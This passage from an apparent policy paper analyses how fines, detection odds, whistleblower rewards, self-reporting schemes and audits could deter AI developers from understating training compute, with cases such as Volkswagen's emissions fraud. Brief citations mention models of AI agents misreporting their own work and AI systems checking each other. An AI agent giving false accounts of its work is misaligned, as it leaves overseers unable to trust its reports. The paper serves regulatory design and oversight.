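The EU's maximum fine would make underreporting unprofitable for a large provider even if the Commission caught only one offender in ten. A more typical fine would not, and for most companies even the maximum is too small to deter a slight understatement that the Commission would almost never catch. In the United States, a single state or federal fine is far too small to deter a developer that expects to gain millions. But companies don't always weigh expected fines against gains. Some seem to obey rules that regulators rarely enforce, and others take risks that cost them billions.

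### The deterrence argument

Economists usually treat lawbreaking as a choice with costs and benefits. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, proposed that people commit an offense if they expect to do better from it than from the lawful alternatives. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000) surveys the theory that developed from this idea. Applied to training compute, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

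1. A developer underreports only if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose.
2. Its expected loss is the chance of a penalty multiplied by everything the penalty would cost it.
3. The people who choose the figure share the company's gains and losses and judge the chance of a penalty roughly correctly.
4. The law makes the expected loss larger than the gain.
5. Therefore, developers don't underreport.

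The fourth premise holds when

p × (F + L) > G.

- p is the detection probability, the chance that a false figure leads to a penalty.
- F is the fine the authority would actually impose, which may be far below the fine ceiling.
- L is everything else the developer would lose, such as legal fees, customers and the right to sell the model.
- G is what the developer gains from the false figure.

The break-even probability of a penalty is the gain divided by the loss, G / (F + L). If the developer thinks its chance of a penalty is lower than this, it expects to gain more than it loses by underreporting.

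The formula assumes that a developer keeps its gain even if it is caught. This is mostly true of skipped safety work, because nobody can go back and assess a model's risks before its release. If the authority could take the gain away, the condition would be p × (F + L + G) > G. With a gain of €20 million and a fine of €300 million, the break-even probability would fall only from 6.7% to 6.25%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for AI agents that report on their own work.

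Economists don't always want to deter every offense. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that when the probability of detection is fixed, the ideal fine is the harm divided by that probability. An offender then pays for the harm on average, so it offends only if its gain exceeds that harm. If a false compute figure did €5 million of expected harm and the authority caught one offender in ten, the fine would be €50 million. A developer that gained €20 million from lying would still lie, because it would pay only €5 million on average, and society would be better off by the theory's measure.

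Legislators are unlikely to accept that result for rules meant to prevent catastrophes, partly because nobody can measure the expected harm from an unexamined model. The sanction therefore has to exceed the gain from underreporting.

Becker's essay also contains the standard case for high fines. Raising the probability of detection (p) requires more investigators, but raising the fine (F) costs the state almost nothing, so the state can get the same deterrence more cheaply with a large fine and few inspections. The fine ceiling limits how far an authority can take this approach.

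### What a developer gains

A developer that underreports its training compute can avoid compliance costs, release its model sooner, keep its plans secret and attract less attention from regulators.

A provider whose first model crosses the EU threshold might need 30 people, at €300,000 a year each, to assess systemic risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, plus €1 million a year for outside evaluators. Hiding the model for two years would then save the provider €20 million. These inputs are guesses, and a provider that had to rebuild its security could save much more.

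Published estimates of compliance costs don't help much. The Commerce Department's estimate in the Federal Register, 5,000 hours a year across all companies, covers only reporting, not safety work. An agency that wants to adopt a rule also has reason to estimate its cost low, and companies that oppose the rule have reason to estimate it high. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, a study of pollution control in Norway, note that reliable data on firms' compliance costs are generally hard to obtain.

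The AI Act doesn't make providers wait for approval, so underreporting compute brings a release forward only by the time that risk assessment would have taken. If that is four weeks and the model earns €1 billion a year, the provider receives about €77 million of revenue earlier, most of which it would have received anyway. If competitors would have permanently taken a tenth of those sales during the delay, the gain is about €8 million in revenue, and less in profit.

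The secrecy a provider gains by underreporting is harder to value. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, which reveals its plans to officials. Officials must protect trade secrets, but the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could give competitors some information.

The value of avoiding scrutiny depends on what officials would find. A company with good practices would save some of its lawyers' time. One with poor security might also avoid further fines, so its gain from hiding the compute could be much larger than the cost of the safety work.

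For many developers the gain from underreporting, G, is close to zero. If a model's training compute is plainly ten times the threshold, few people would believe a reported figure below it, and the Commission could designate the model for its capabilities anyway. A developer that already tests its models, reports incidents and guards against theft would save little more than the cost of filing a notice by underreporting.

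The gain from underreporting is probably largest for a company that has just crossed the threshold for the first time and has no safety team. That company is also the most likely to escape detection, because it needs to understate its compute only slightly.

### Break-even probabilities

The thresholds in this paragraph are for a G of 20 million, in euros or dollars, and a developer that loses nothing except the fine. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU ceiling is €300 million, so the fine deters underreporting if p is above 6.7%. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the ceiling, p would have to be above 67%. A tenth is realistic, since the Commission's fines for false information in merger cases were between 5% and 22% of their approximate ceilings.

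A provider with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million. If it gained €20 million from underreporting, it would keep €5 million even if it were certain to pay the maximum. A developer that gained $20 million would keep $19 million after paying one $1 million state penalty, and almost the full amount after paying the $10,000 fine in the U.S. Code.

At the other extreme, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, as it normally does in competition cases, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion and the break-even probability would be 0.17%. A fine one-tenth that size would still deter underreporting if p were above 1.7%.

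The table shows the break-even probability for three sizes of gain. "Never" means the fine wouldn't deter underreporting even if the developer were certain to pay it.

| Fine | Gain of 2 million | Gain of 20 million | Gain of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ceiling, Alphabet ($12 billion) | 0.02% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| EU ceiling, €10 billion turnover (€300 million) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 67% |
| A tenth of that ceiling (€30 million) | 6.7% | 67% | Never |
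| EU ceiling, €50 million turnover (€15 million) | 13% | Never | Never |
| California and New York, counting the most violations ($33 million) | 6% | 61% | Never |
| One state violation ($1 million) | Never | Never | Never |
| Federal false statement, at twice the gain | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Defense Production Act, by its own terms ($10,000) | Never | Never | Never |

A gain of $20 million is probably too high an assumption for the state laws, whose duties are lighter than the EU's. If a developer would save $500,000 by ignoring California's law, a single $1 million penalty would deter it if p were above 50%. If it would save $2 million, a single penalty would not be enough at any p, but $1 million penalties for each of four violations would deter it if p were above 50%.

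The number of violations can matter as much as the fine for each one, but compute misreporting produces few violations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A court that counts each false figure or missing document as a violation will therefore usually find only a few.

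The federal fine of twice the gain rises with the gain, G, but it can deter on its own only if the government catches more than half of offenders. In general, a fine of k times the gain deters only if the probability of being caught, p, is above 1/k. If an authority catches one offender in 20, the fine has to be more than 20 times the gain.

A fine that large may conflict with Article 101 of the AI Act, which requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" (European Commission's consolidated text). A provider that had saved €20 million could argue that a €400 million fine was disproportionate to its offense. The Commission could answer that a smaller fine wouldn't dissuade anybody, and that it should measure proportion against the danger to the public rather than the money saved.

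The size of the understatement matters more than any of these details. Suppose p is about 1% for a provider that understates its total by a fifth, and 44% for one that understates it tenfold. A maximum fine of €300 million then gives an expected sanction of €3 million for the smaller understatement and €132 million for the larger. If either would gain the provider €20 million, the fine deters only the larger. To deter the smaller, the fine would have to exceed €2 billion, which the 3% ceiling allows only for companies with a turnover above about €67 billion.

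### When the fine arrives

A developer benefits from a false figure immediately but pays any fine years later. The Commission took two to six years to fine companies for false merger information. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a €300 million fine due in six years is equivalent to a €169 million fine today. The break-even probability for a gain of €20 million then rises from 6.7% to about 12%. For a start-up with a discount rate of 20%, the same fine would be equivalent to about €100 million today, and the break-even probability would be 20%.

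Growth counteracts the effect of delay, because the EU ceiling would probably rise with the provider's turnover. If turnover doubled during those six years, the ceiling would be €600 million, worth about €339 million today at the 10% discount rate. Delay therefore weakens the EU's fines mostly for companies that grow slowly or don't expect to survive, but it weakens the state penalties for every company because their maximums are fixed in dollars.

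### Who pays inside the company

Employees choose the compute figure a company reports, and their interests may differ from those of its shareholders. For example, an executive might own 0.1% of the company and stand to receive a €2 million bonus if a model launches this year. A €300 million fine would cost the executive about €300,000 through those shares. The executive would therefore gain financially from underreporting to meet the launch date, even if discovery were certain, unless the company recovered the bonus or the executive lost the job.

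Fining executives personally may not deter underreporting if it is still profitable for the company. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that sets its manager's pay to maximize profits after fines. If misconduct is still profitable, the company can respond to a fine on the manager by offering more shares, insurance or reimbursement, which can cancel much, and sometimes all, of the fine's effect.

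The model assumes that the law is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, so it doesn't show how often that is true. It does show that penalties on managers don't reliably make up for a company fine that is too small. If the company fine is large enough, shareholders have good reason to write contracts that discourage lying.

Prison is harder to pass on to the company, which cannot serve an employee's sentence. Polinsky and Shavell explain that prison can be useful when employees can cause more harm than they could ever pay for, since an employer can take only money from them. Executives who lie to a US agency can be imprisoned, but the EU AI Act provides only for fines and orders against the company.

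It can also be unclear who made the decision. An engineer may assume low utilization, a manager may assume a short run, and a lawyer may conclude from the resulting total that no notice is due. A company can therefore underreport without any of them deciding to lie. Admati and colleagues note that responsibility spread across a corporation makes it difficult to hold individuals accountable, which weakens deterrence.

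### What developers believe about detection

Deterrence depends on what providers believe the probability of detection is, not on the true probability. If a provider believes it is 2% when it is actually 10%, it calculates an expected fine of €6 million instead of €30 million, and underreports to gain €20 million. A provider that believes the probability is 20% when it is actually 2% reports honestly because it overestimates the risk. Polinsky and Shavell point out that extra enforcement may take time to change people's beliefs, which makes it a worse investment.

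Developers have little evidence for estimating their chance of being fined, because the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any AI provider so far. They might look to other corporate offenses. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies come to light. If the chance of being fined for underreporting were also one third, a €300 million fine would deter underreporting that gained a developer up to €100 million, while a €30 million fine would deter it only for gains up to €10 million.

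Doubling the probability of detection, p, raises the expected sanction as much as doubling the penalty, F + L, so the formula alone doesn't show that either deters more. Judges and criminologists often say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the same formula to companies that handle personal data, also treats detection as more effective than the penalty. Becker showed that raising p deters more than raising the fine only if offenders like risk, and deters less if they dislike it.

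Some AI start-ups may behave as though they like risk. A company that will either dominate its market or run out of money has little to lose from a fine that arrives after the money is gone, because it couldn't pay. A large, established company has more to lose and more reason to avoid a gamble. Another, simpler argument for raising p is that legislators have fixed the fine ceilings and p is probably very low for small understatements.

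Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence too, because deterrence depends on how much lying adds to a developer's chance of a penalty. Suppose a developer that lies has a 10% chance of a €300 million fine, but an honest developer near the threshold has a 4% chance because its estimate might look careless. Lying then adds only six percentage points, or €18 million in expected fines, so a lie that gains €20 million is profitable. If honest developers faced no risk of a fine, lying would add €30 million and the same lie would lose money. Protecting good-faith estimates from penalties therefore helps to deter dishonest ones, provided that dishonest developers can't easily use the same protection.

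### Losses other than the fine

A company caught lying may lose more from reputational damage than from the fine. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated that US companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much from reputational damage as from legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that the fall in market value was about the same size as the legal penalties, so reputational damage explained little of the loss.

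How much business and investment a company loses after misconduct probably depends on who was harmed. Investors and customers stop dealing with a company that cheated them, but they may not care much if it harmed somebody else. A developer that reports a false compute figure deceives the regulator and may endanger the public, but its customers get the model they paid for, perhaps sooner. In that respect, misreporting compute is closer to pollution than to accounting fraud. Some customers might still leave, especially banks and governments that rely on the developer's assurances about safety.

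These losses could determine whether a modest fine deters underreporting. If a company would gain €20 million and faces only a €30 million fine, the break-even probability is 67%. If it also lost 7.5 times the fine through damage to its reputation, the total loss would be €255 million and the break-even probability about 8%. An order to withdraw the model could cost even more, though such an order is unlikely for a false figure alone.

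### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide by September 2015, when US authorities made the fraud public. Fines, settlements, buybacks and repairs have since cost it more than €30 billion. Admati and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a well-known example of how hard it is to deter misconduct that can go undetected for years.

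If cheating saved Volkswagen €300 a car, which is a rough guess, the total gain was €3.3 billion. With a loss of €30 billion if caught, the expected loss would equal that gain at an 11% chance of discovery. Someone at Volkswagen who foresaw that loss and put the chance of discovery at even 20% should have refused to cheat.

One explanation is that Volkswagen misjudged the size of the loss. When investors sued it, the company said in 2016 that earlier US fines in such cases had been moderate. The largest had been $100 million, which Hyundai and Kia paid in 2014 over about 1.1 million cars, or roughly $91 a car. US law allowed up to $37,500 a car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars that US authorities first identified. That maximum was public, but the company apparently gave more weight to past fines.

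If the Commission's first fines for false compute figures are about as low as its merger fines, AI developers will probably plan around those amounts rather than the 3% ceiling.

Volkswagen may also have thought that discovery was unlikely. Researchers at West Virginia University, working on a project for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Anyone could have bought a car and done this. Outsiders can't repeat a training run, so a developer that underreports its compute has less to fear from them than Volkswagen did.

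The fraud also became harder to end as it went on. When regulators asked about the road tests, Volkswagen gave false explanations for more than a year. By then, admitting the fraud would have meant paying for millions of cars it had already sold. A provider that has hidden a model for three years is in a similar position, because an honest answer to the AI Office would expose three years of missing safety work.

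The Volkswagen case shows that an enormous loss can fail to deter fraud, but not how often it fails. It is a single case, famous because deterrence failed, and companies that considered a similar fraud and decided against it left no scandal to study.

### Why firms comply when fines are small

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington described the opposite puzzle, based on three observations that Nyborg and Telle quote. US regulators rarely inspected most polluters and seldom fined the violators they found, yet they thought that firms complied much of the time. If this is right, the formula underestimates compliance, and AI developers might report honestly even though the expected fine is small.

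Harrington's own explanation was that regulators treat firms according to their records. In his model, the regulator rarely inspects firms with good records, but moves violators into a second group that faces frequent inspections and real fines. Suppose compliance costs a firm in the strict group €100,000 a year, and its expected fine for violating is €60,000. Complying costs €40,000 more, but it also gives the firm a chance to return to the lenient group, where it can save money by violating at little risk. That chance may be worth more than €40,000. Firms in the strict group therefore comply more than the fine alone would lead them to.

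The AI Office could copy this by watching a provider's later models closely after one careless estimate. The method works best when a company expects to deal with the regulator many times, but a developer that trains one large model a year has few chances to regain the regulator's trust. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also found that Harrington's result need not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, and both conditions apply to AI developers. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two inspection groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to people's limited ability to find the best strategy.

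Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, offered a different explanation. A regulator that deals with the same firm in several places may overlook some violations in return for compliance elsewhere. The AI Office might, for example, tolerate a late notice from a provider that cooperates fully on safety tests. A lack of fines would then be a poor guide to the regulator's influence.

People may also follow rules because they think they should. Polinsky and Shavell describe how guilt and other people's disapproval can partly replace law enforcement, though they warn that large private gains often outweigh moral motives. Many AI researchers care about safety, so moral motives could matter in AI companies, but only if those who do care know how the company arrived at its compute figure.

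Nyborg and Telle doubt that there was much of a puzzle. They studied Norwegian firms that must report their own emissions, a setting unusually close to compute reporting. The pollution authority inspected these firms once every 27 months on average and usually answered a violation with a warning letter. Serious violations were still rare, so Norway seemed at first to fit Harrington's pattern.

In fact, the firms behaved much as the formula predicts. They often committed minor violations, which the authority hardly punished, but seldom committed serious ones, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, with a maximum of 15 years in prison. Deliberately misreporting emissions was itself a serious crime. The inspections were also more effective than their frequency suggests, because inspectors could spend days in a plant checking equipment and internal routines that a firm couldn't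 easily fake.

Nyborg and Telle stated the conclusion more cautiously in the version published two years later, *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), calling the pattern "less paradoxical". Their data cover only Norway, but they also found that many later papers on the puzzle ultimately relied on evidence from Harrington or his sources, and that some US and British studies had found violation rates far above 50%. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest violations of the US Clean Air Act were profitable even after the fines.

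If AI developers behave like the Norwegian firms, most will not hide a model that is far above a threshold, but many will choose assumptions that favor them when a model is close to one. The break-even figures suggest the same. There is much weaker evidence that companies report honestly without a credible penalty, at least when they gain from a false figure.

### False reports in models of AI regulation

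Some recent economic models of AI regulation don't account for companies lying. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines can raise spending on safety, but assumes perfect enforcement. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an AI company has deleted data from a model. It includes a fine and a chance of detection, but assumes the auditor already knows the AI model's relevant characteristics, for example from a register under the AI Act. An authority checking reports of training compute, however, doesn't know how much compute was used. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges that AI firms might manipulate the information they share, much as banks game stress tests, and treats when to inspect them as an open question.

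In models that do include false reports, larger fines may not deter more, because the authority has its own costs and may stop checking if it expects honesty. Assume that an inspection costs it €1 million, always exposes a false figure, and is worth €10 million to the public when it does. The authority will inspect only if it thinks at least one developer in ten is lying. If fewer lie, it stops, and lying becomes profitable again. The two sides settle where one developer in ten lies and the authority inspects just often enough for lying to break even. For a gain of €20 million and a fine of €300 million, that means inspecting 6.7% of the time.

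Doubling the fine then halves the inspection rate to 3.3%, and one developer in ten still lies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the same logic to AI systems that check each other's work, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It notes that researchers disagree about whether the result holds with repeated play or many players. The AI Office will deal with the same few companies for years, so it has reason to build a reputation for checking even when a single inspection doesn't seem worth the money.

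The paradox disappears if the regulator commits to inspecting. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) presents a general model of regulation in which the regulator commits in advance to checking reports with a fixed probability, whatever they contain. If an inspection finds a false report, the regulator corrects its effects, so the developer loses the gain and also pays a fine. With a gain of €20 million and a fine of €300 million, a developer would lose on average by lying if the probability of inspection were above 6.25%.

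The regulator can add a margin in case it has underestimated the gain, which is useful for compute because nobody outside a company knows what it would save by lying. Checking 9.4% of the time, for example, would deter gains of up to about €30 million. But in the model a check always reveals the truth, and a real check would often miss a slight understatement.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the chance of an audit depends on what each party reports. An AI authority could use this approach to focus its audits on compute figures just below the threshold, if providers had to report figures below it.

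*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) models the situation closest to misreporting training compute. A company that uses an AI system tells the regulator how often it will use the system in different situations, and auditors test the system on that mix. The company can make the system look safer than it is by overstating the share of easy situations. The regulator later observes the actual use and charges a penalty based on how poorly the declaration matches it. An honest declaration brings the lowest expected penalty, but a company may still misstate its use slightly to pass the audit. The penalty therefore limits misreporting but does not guarantee honesty.

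A similar penalty for compute would rise with the gap between the reported and actual totals. It would work better against large understatements than small ones, because a small understatement can benefit a developer as much as a large one. A provider that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can escape every duty tied to the EU threshold by understating its total by a tenth. If the penalty rose with the square of the gap, that provider would pay 1/81 of what it would pay for understating the total by nine tenths.

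## Sanctions and incentives other than larger fines

A legislature can deter underreporting without raising the maximum fine. Deterrence requires p × (F + L) > G, so a legislature can raise the chance of a penalty (p), add losses (L) other than the fine (F), or shrink the gain from underreporting (G). It can also make individual executives share the company's loss. Most of these measures are already used in other fields.

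| Measure | What it changes | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Fine based on the gain | F rises with G | US pollution penalties |
| Daily fine | F rises with time | EU competition law |
| Loss of market access | L | EU chemicals law, US government contracts |
| Officer's signature | Who bears the loss, and the chance of proving fault | Accounts of US-listed companies |
| Payments to informants | p | US securities law |
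| Lower penalty for self-correction | Replaces a risk of F with a smaller, certain payment | US pollution law |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | p | Bank supervision |
| Duties that don't depend on compute | G | Partly in the EU and New York |

### Fines tied to the gain or charged by the day

A fixed maximum fine does not deter a developer that stands to gain more than the fine by misreporting. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) addresses this problem by estimating how much a polluter saved through the violation, then adding an amount for its seriousness. The estimate distinguishes spending the company avoided from spending it only postponed.

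Suppose an AI provider hid a model for two years, skipping risk assessments that would have cost €5 million a year and delaying a €10 million security upgrade. It would save €10 million on the assessments and, at a 10% annual discount rate, about €1.7 million by delaying the upgrade. If the chance of detection were 10%, the fine would have to exceed €117 million for the expected penalty to outweigh those savings.

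The AI Office could only estimate what the company would have spent, but it could base the estimate on the costs of providers that did notify. The multiplier is a harder problem. If the chance of detection were 1%, as it might be for a slight understatement of compute, the fine would have to exceed €1.17 billion, which a court would probably find disproportionate. Gain-based fines therefore suit concealment that an authority has a fair chance of detecting.

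Daily fines work best for forcing a company to hand over records. In competition cases, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to supply information the Commission has formally ordered. For a provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is almost €1.4 million a day. In 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days, for not giving competitors complete and accurate technical information.

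A legislature could also count the days from when the company first reported the false figure. The fine would then grow with the gain, so waiting wouldn't make the lie more profitable. But a company that had lied for three years would owe three years of fines if it confessed, which gives it a strong reason to keep lying. Counting only from the authority's demand avoids this but doesn't punish the earlier concealment.

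### Loss of market access

Under EU chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally can't sell it without registering it. This rule, known as "no data, no market", resembles a compute threshold because the company calculates its own tonnage. New York similarly requires large frontier developers to have a current disclosure statement on file. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model.

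Governments can also refuse to buy from a company that has lied. US agencies can bar a contractor for making false statements, usually for up to three years. Over a three-year ban, a developer with $500 million a year in federal sales and a 20% profit margin would lose about $300 million in profit, close to the maximum EU fine for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion.

Barring a company from a market can hurt people who did nothing wrong, so authorities hesitate to do it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies after its conviction for obstruction of justice in 2002 and soon collapsed. Three years later, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. An authority could instead bar new releases until the developer files a correct figure, without affecting existing customers. But it would still have to check the figures that companies file and find companies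 that wrongly claim not to be covered.

### A named officer's signature

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each US-listed company to certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification was willful. When misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two officers may also have to repay bonuses.

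Requiring one executive to sign the report of training compute would give that executive a reason to ask how the engineers and lawyers arrived at the total. It would also make it harder for the executive to argue later that somebody else had made the decision.

Recovering a bonus is a weak deterrent on its own. An executive who underreports to get a €2 million launch bonus, and who would lose that bonus and another €300,000 through shares if discovered, would still expect to profit unless the chance of discovery were above 87%. Most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of prison or losing the job.

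The evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley is mixed. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. When the securities regulator made executives at more than 900 large companies swear to their accounts in 2002, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no significant reaction in share prices. Investors may already have known which companies to trust. The act also created a new regulator for auditors and required better internal controls, so any improvement in reporting since then can't be credited to executives' signatures alone.

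California came close to adopting a similar rule for AI. The June 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. The start-up investor Y Combinator and other opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, removed the perjury clause that August, before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

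That objection is weaker for a compute total. Perjury requires the signer to know the statement is false, so an honest miscount wouldn't qualify. SB 1047 would have required an officer to vouch for compliance with broad safety duties, on which experts disagree, but a company's records show the number of chips and the dates of a training run. An officer could certify a range and state how the company counted disputed items.

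The larger flaw was that only developers of covered models had to sign, so a company that counted its compute as below the threshold would have certified nothing. A certificate would deter underreporting better if every company that trained a model above, say, a tenth of the threshold had to certify its largest training compute total each year.

Some developers may come partly under Sarbanes-Oxley by listing on the stock market. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September. If a listed developer hid a model from the AI Office and faced a fine large enough to matter to investors, its officers could be certifying a misleading report.

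### Payments to informants

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10–30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

Money seems to change who reports fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often collect a reward under federal law, but only 14% elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to these rewards, so they may not explain the whole gap. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to SEC rewards with companies whose insiders could already claim rewards under state law. Accounting fraud fell more in the newly exposed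 group, which suggests that the rewards prevented some fraud as well as revealing it.

If a reward doubled each insider's chance of exposing a false compute figure from 3% to 6%, the chance that at least one of 20 insiders exposes it would rise from 46% to 71%. With five insiders, it would rise from 14% to 27%.

Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty only attracts them if the penalty is large. At the SEC's rates, an employee whose report led to a €30 million fine in the EU could receive €3–9 million, but the AI Office offers confidentiality rather than payment. California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, and the SEC only pays awards when sanctions exceed that amount. An engineer would be unlikely to risk a career in AI for a share of $1 million. A state program would need fixed awards, paid from public funds or from fees on developers.

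Rewards can also attract useless tips and tempt employees to wait while a violation grows. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from two people. It discourages waiting by reducing awards for unreasonable delay. If employees report inside the company first and go to the SEC within 120 days, it dates their tip from the internal report. The AI Office could also receive honest but mistaken tips, because an engineer may see a raw total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without knowing that a quarter of it is recomputation that doesn't count. Officials would have to spend time checking these tips.

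### Lower penalties for owning up

A company that has already misreported needs a reason to correct the figure. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* how an authority can provide one without weakening deterrence.

Suppose the fine is 100 and the detection probability is 10%. A company that violates the law and stays silent expects to pay 10, so it will confess if it can pay 9.9 for certain instead. The offer hardly affects whether companies break the law, because it changes that decision only for a company that would gain between 9.9 and 10 from the violation.

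If a violator that stays silent faces a sanction s with probability p, and one that confesses pays r, violators confess when r is no more than p × s. Setting r equal to p × s leaves deterrence unchanged.

The authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine companies that confess. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies violate the law and the authority examines 10% of all companies. If the 200 confess, it examines 80 companies instead of 100. It must keep examining 10% of those that don't confess, because violators wouldn't confess and pay 9.9 if they had no chance of being examined.

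Other features of the model are useful for compute:

- *Prison.* The threat of prison for false reports makes confessing more attractive. In the model nobody goes to prison, because everyone who would face it confesses.
- *Mistakes.* If examinations miss 30% of violations, silence costs a violator only 7 on average, so the payment for confessing must fall to 7. Self-reporting saves even more in that case, because the authority needs more examinations to deter the same conduct.
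- *Paperwork.* Collecting a payment from everyone who confesses costs more than collecting from the few whom the authority catches. If that cost is high and examinations are cheap, self-reporting may not be worthwhile.

Self-reporting would save officials few examinations in AI, since only a few dozen providers are near or above a threshold. The more important benefit is that officials would learn about the model sooner. Kaplow and Shavell note that an early report of a toxic spill can reduce the damage. Similarly, an early correction would let officials ask for the missing risk assessments while a model was still in use.

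The payment required from a provider that confesses should rise with the size of its understatement. With a €300 million fine, a provider would pay up to its expected sanction to confess, which is €3 million for a slight understatement and €132 million for a tenfold one. If the Commission charged every provider €2.9 million, both kinds would confess, but a provider with a tenfold understatement could gain €20 million by lying, confess later and keep most of the money.

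A provider might then confess to only part of its understatement. Kaplow and Shavell extended their model to violations of different severity and found that the authority should still examine companies that confess to minor violations, though less often than companies that confess to nothing. It should reserve the harshest penalty for false confessions.

A scheme that reduces fines for providers that confess can work for compute only if a provider knows that its figure is wrong, which requires it to recalculate from its logs after training. The provider must also know in advance what penalty it will face if it confesses, which the EU AI Act leaves open. Confessing to EU regulators could also prompt a lawsuit in California, and if that might cost more than the EU discount would save, the provider will stay silent. Finally, the scheme preserves existing deterrence but doesn't add to it, so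 it won't prevent a lie that expected fines are too low to prevent.

Under a simpler EPA program, a company that discovers a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA may still recover what the company saved by not complying. This works well for honest mistakes, but a company that lied because its gain exceeded its expected fine would lose money by confessing and returning the gain. Similarly, under SB 1047's June 2024 text, a developer that had wrongly but honestly exempted its model from the main safety duties would have counted as compliant with the exemption rules if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met those duties.

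Competition authorities get cartel members to confess partly because each fears that another will confess first. A developer that misreports alone has no fellow conspirator to fear in another company, but its employees could create the same pressure if the law gave immunity to the first one to report. Angelucci and Han, in a paper on corporate crime, observe that self-reporting schemes for employees are rare, while schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved.

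### Audits and evaluators inside laboratories

Most of these measures work only if someone can check the reported figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has already mandated audits. Massachusetts could also require independent testing, but only the state Senate has passed the provision (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). It will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January.

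Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and an assignment system would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. A similar arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Anthropic's plan also includes civil penalties for false statements.

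Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further this autumn and proposed evaluators who work inside the laboratories. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes him explaining that, however long its published reports are, Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

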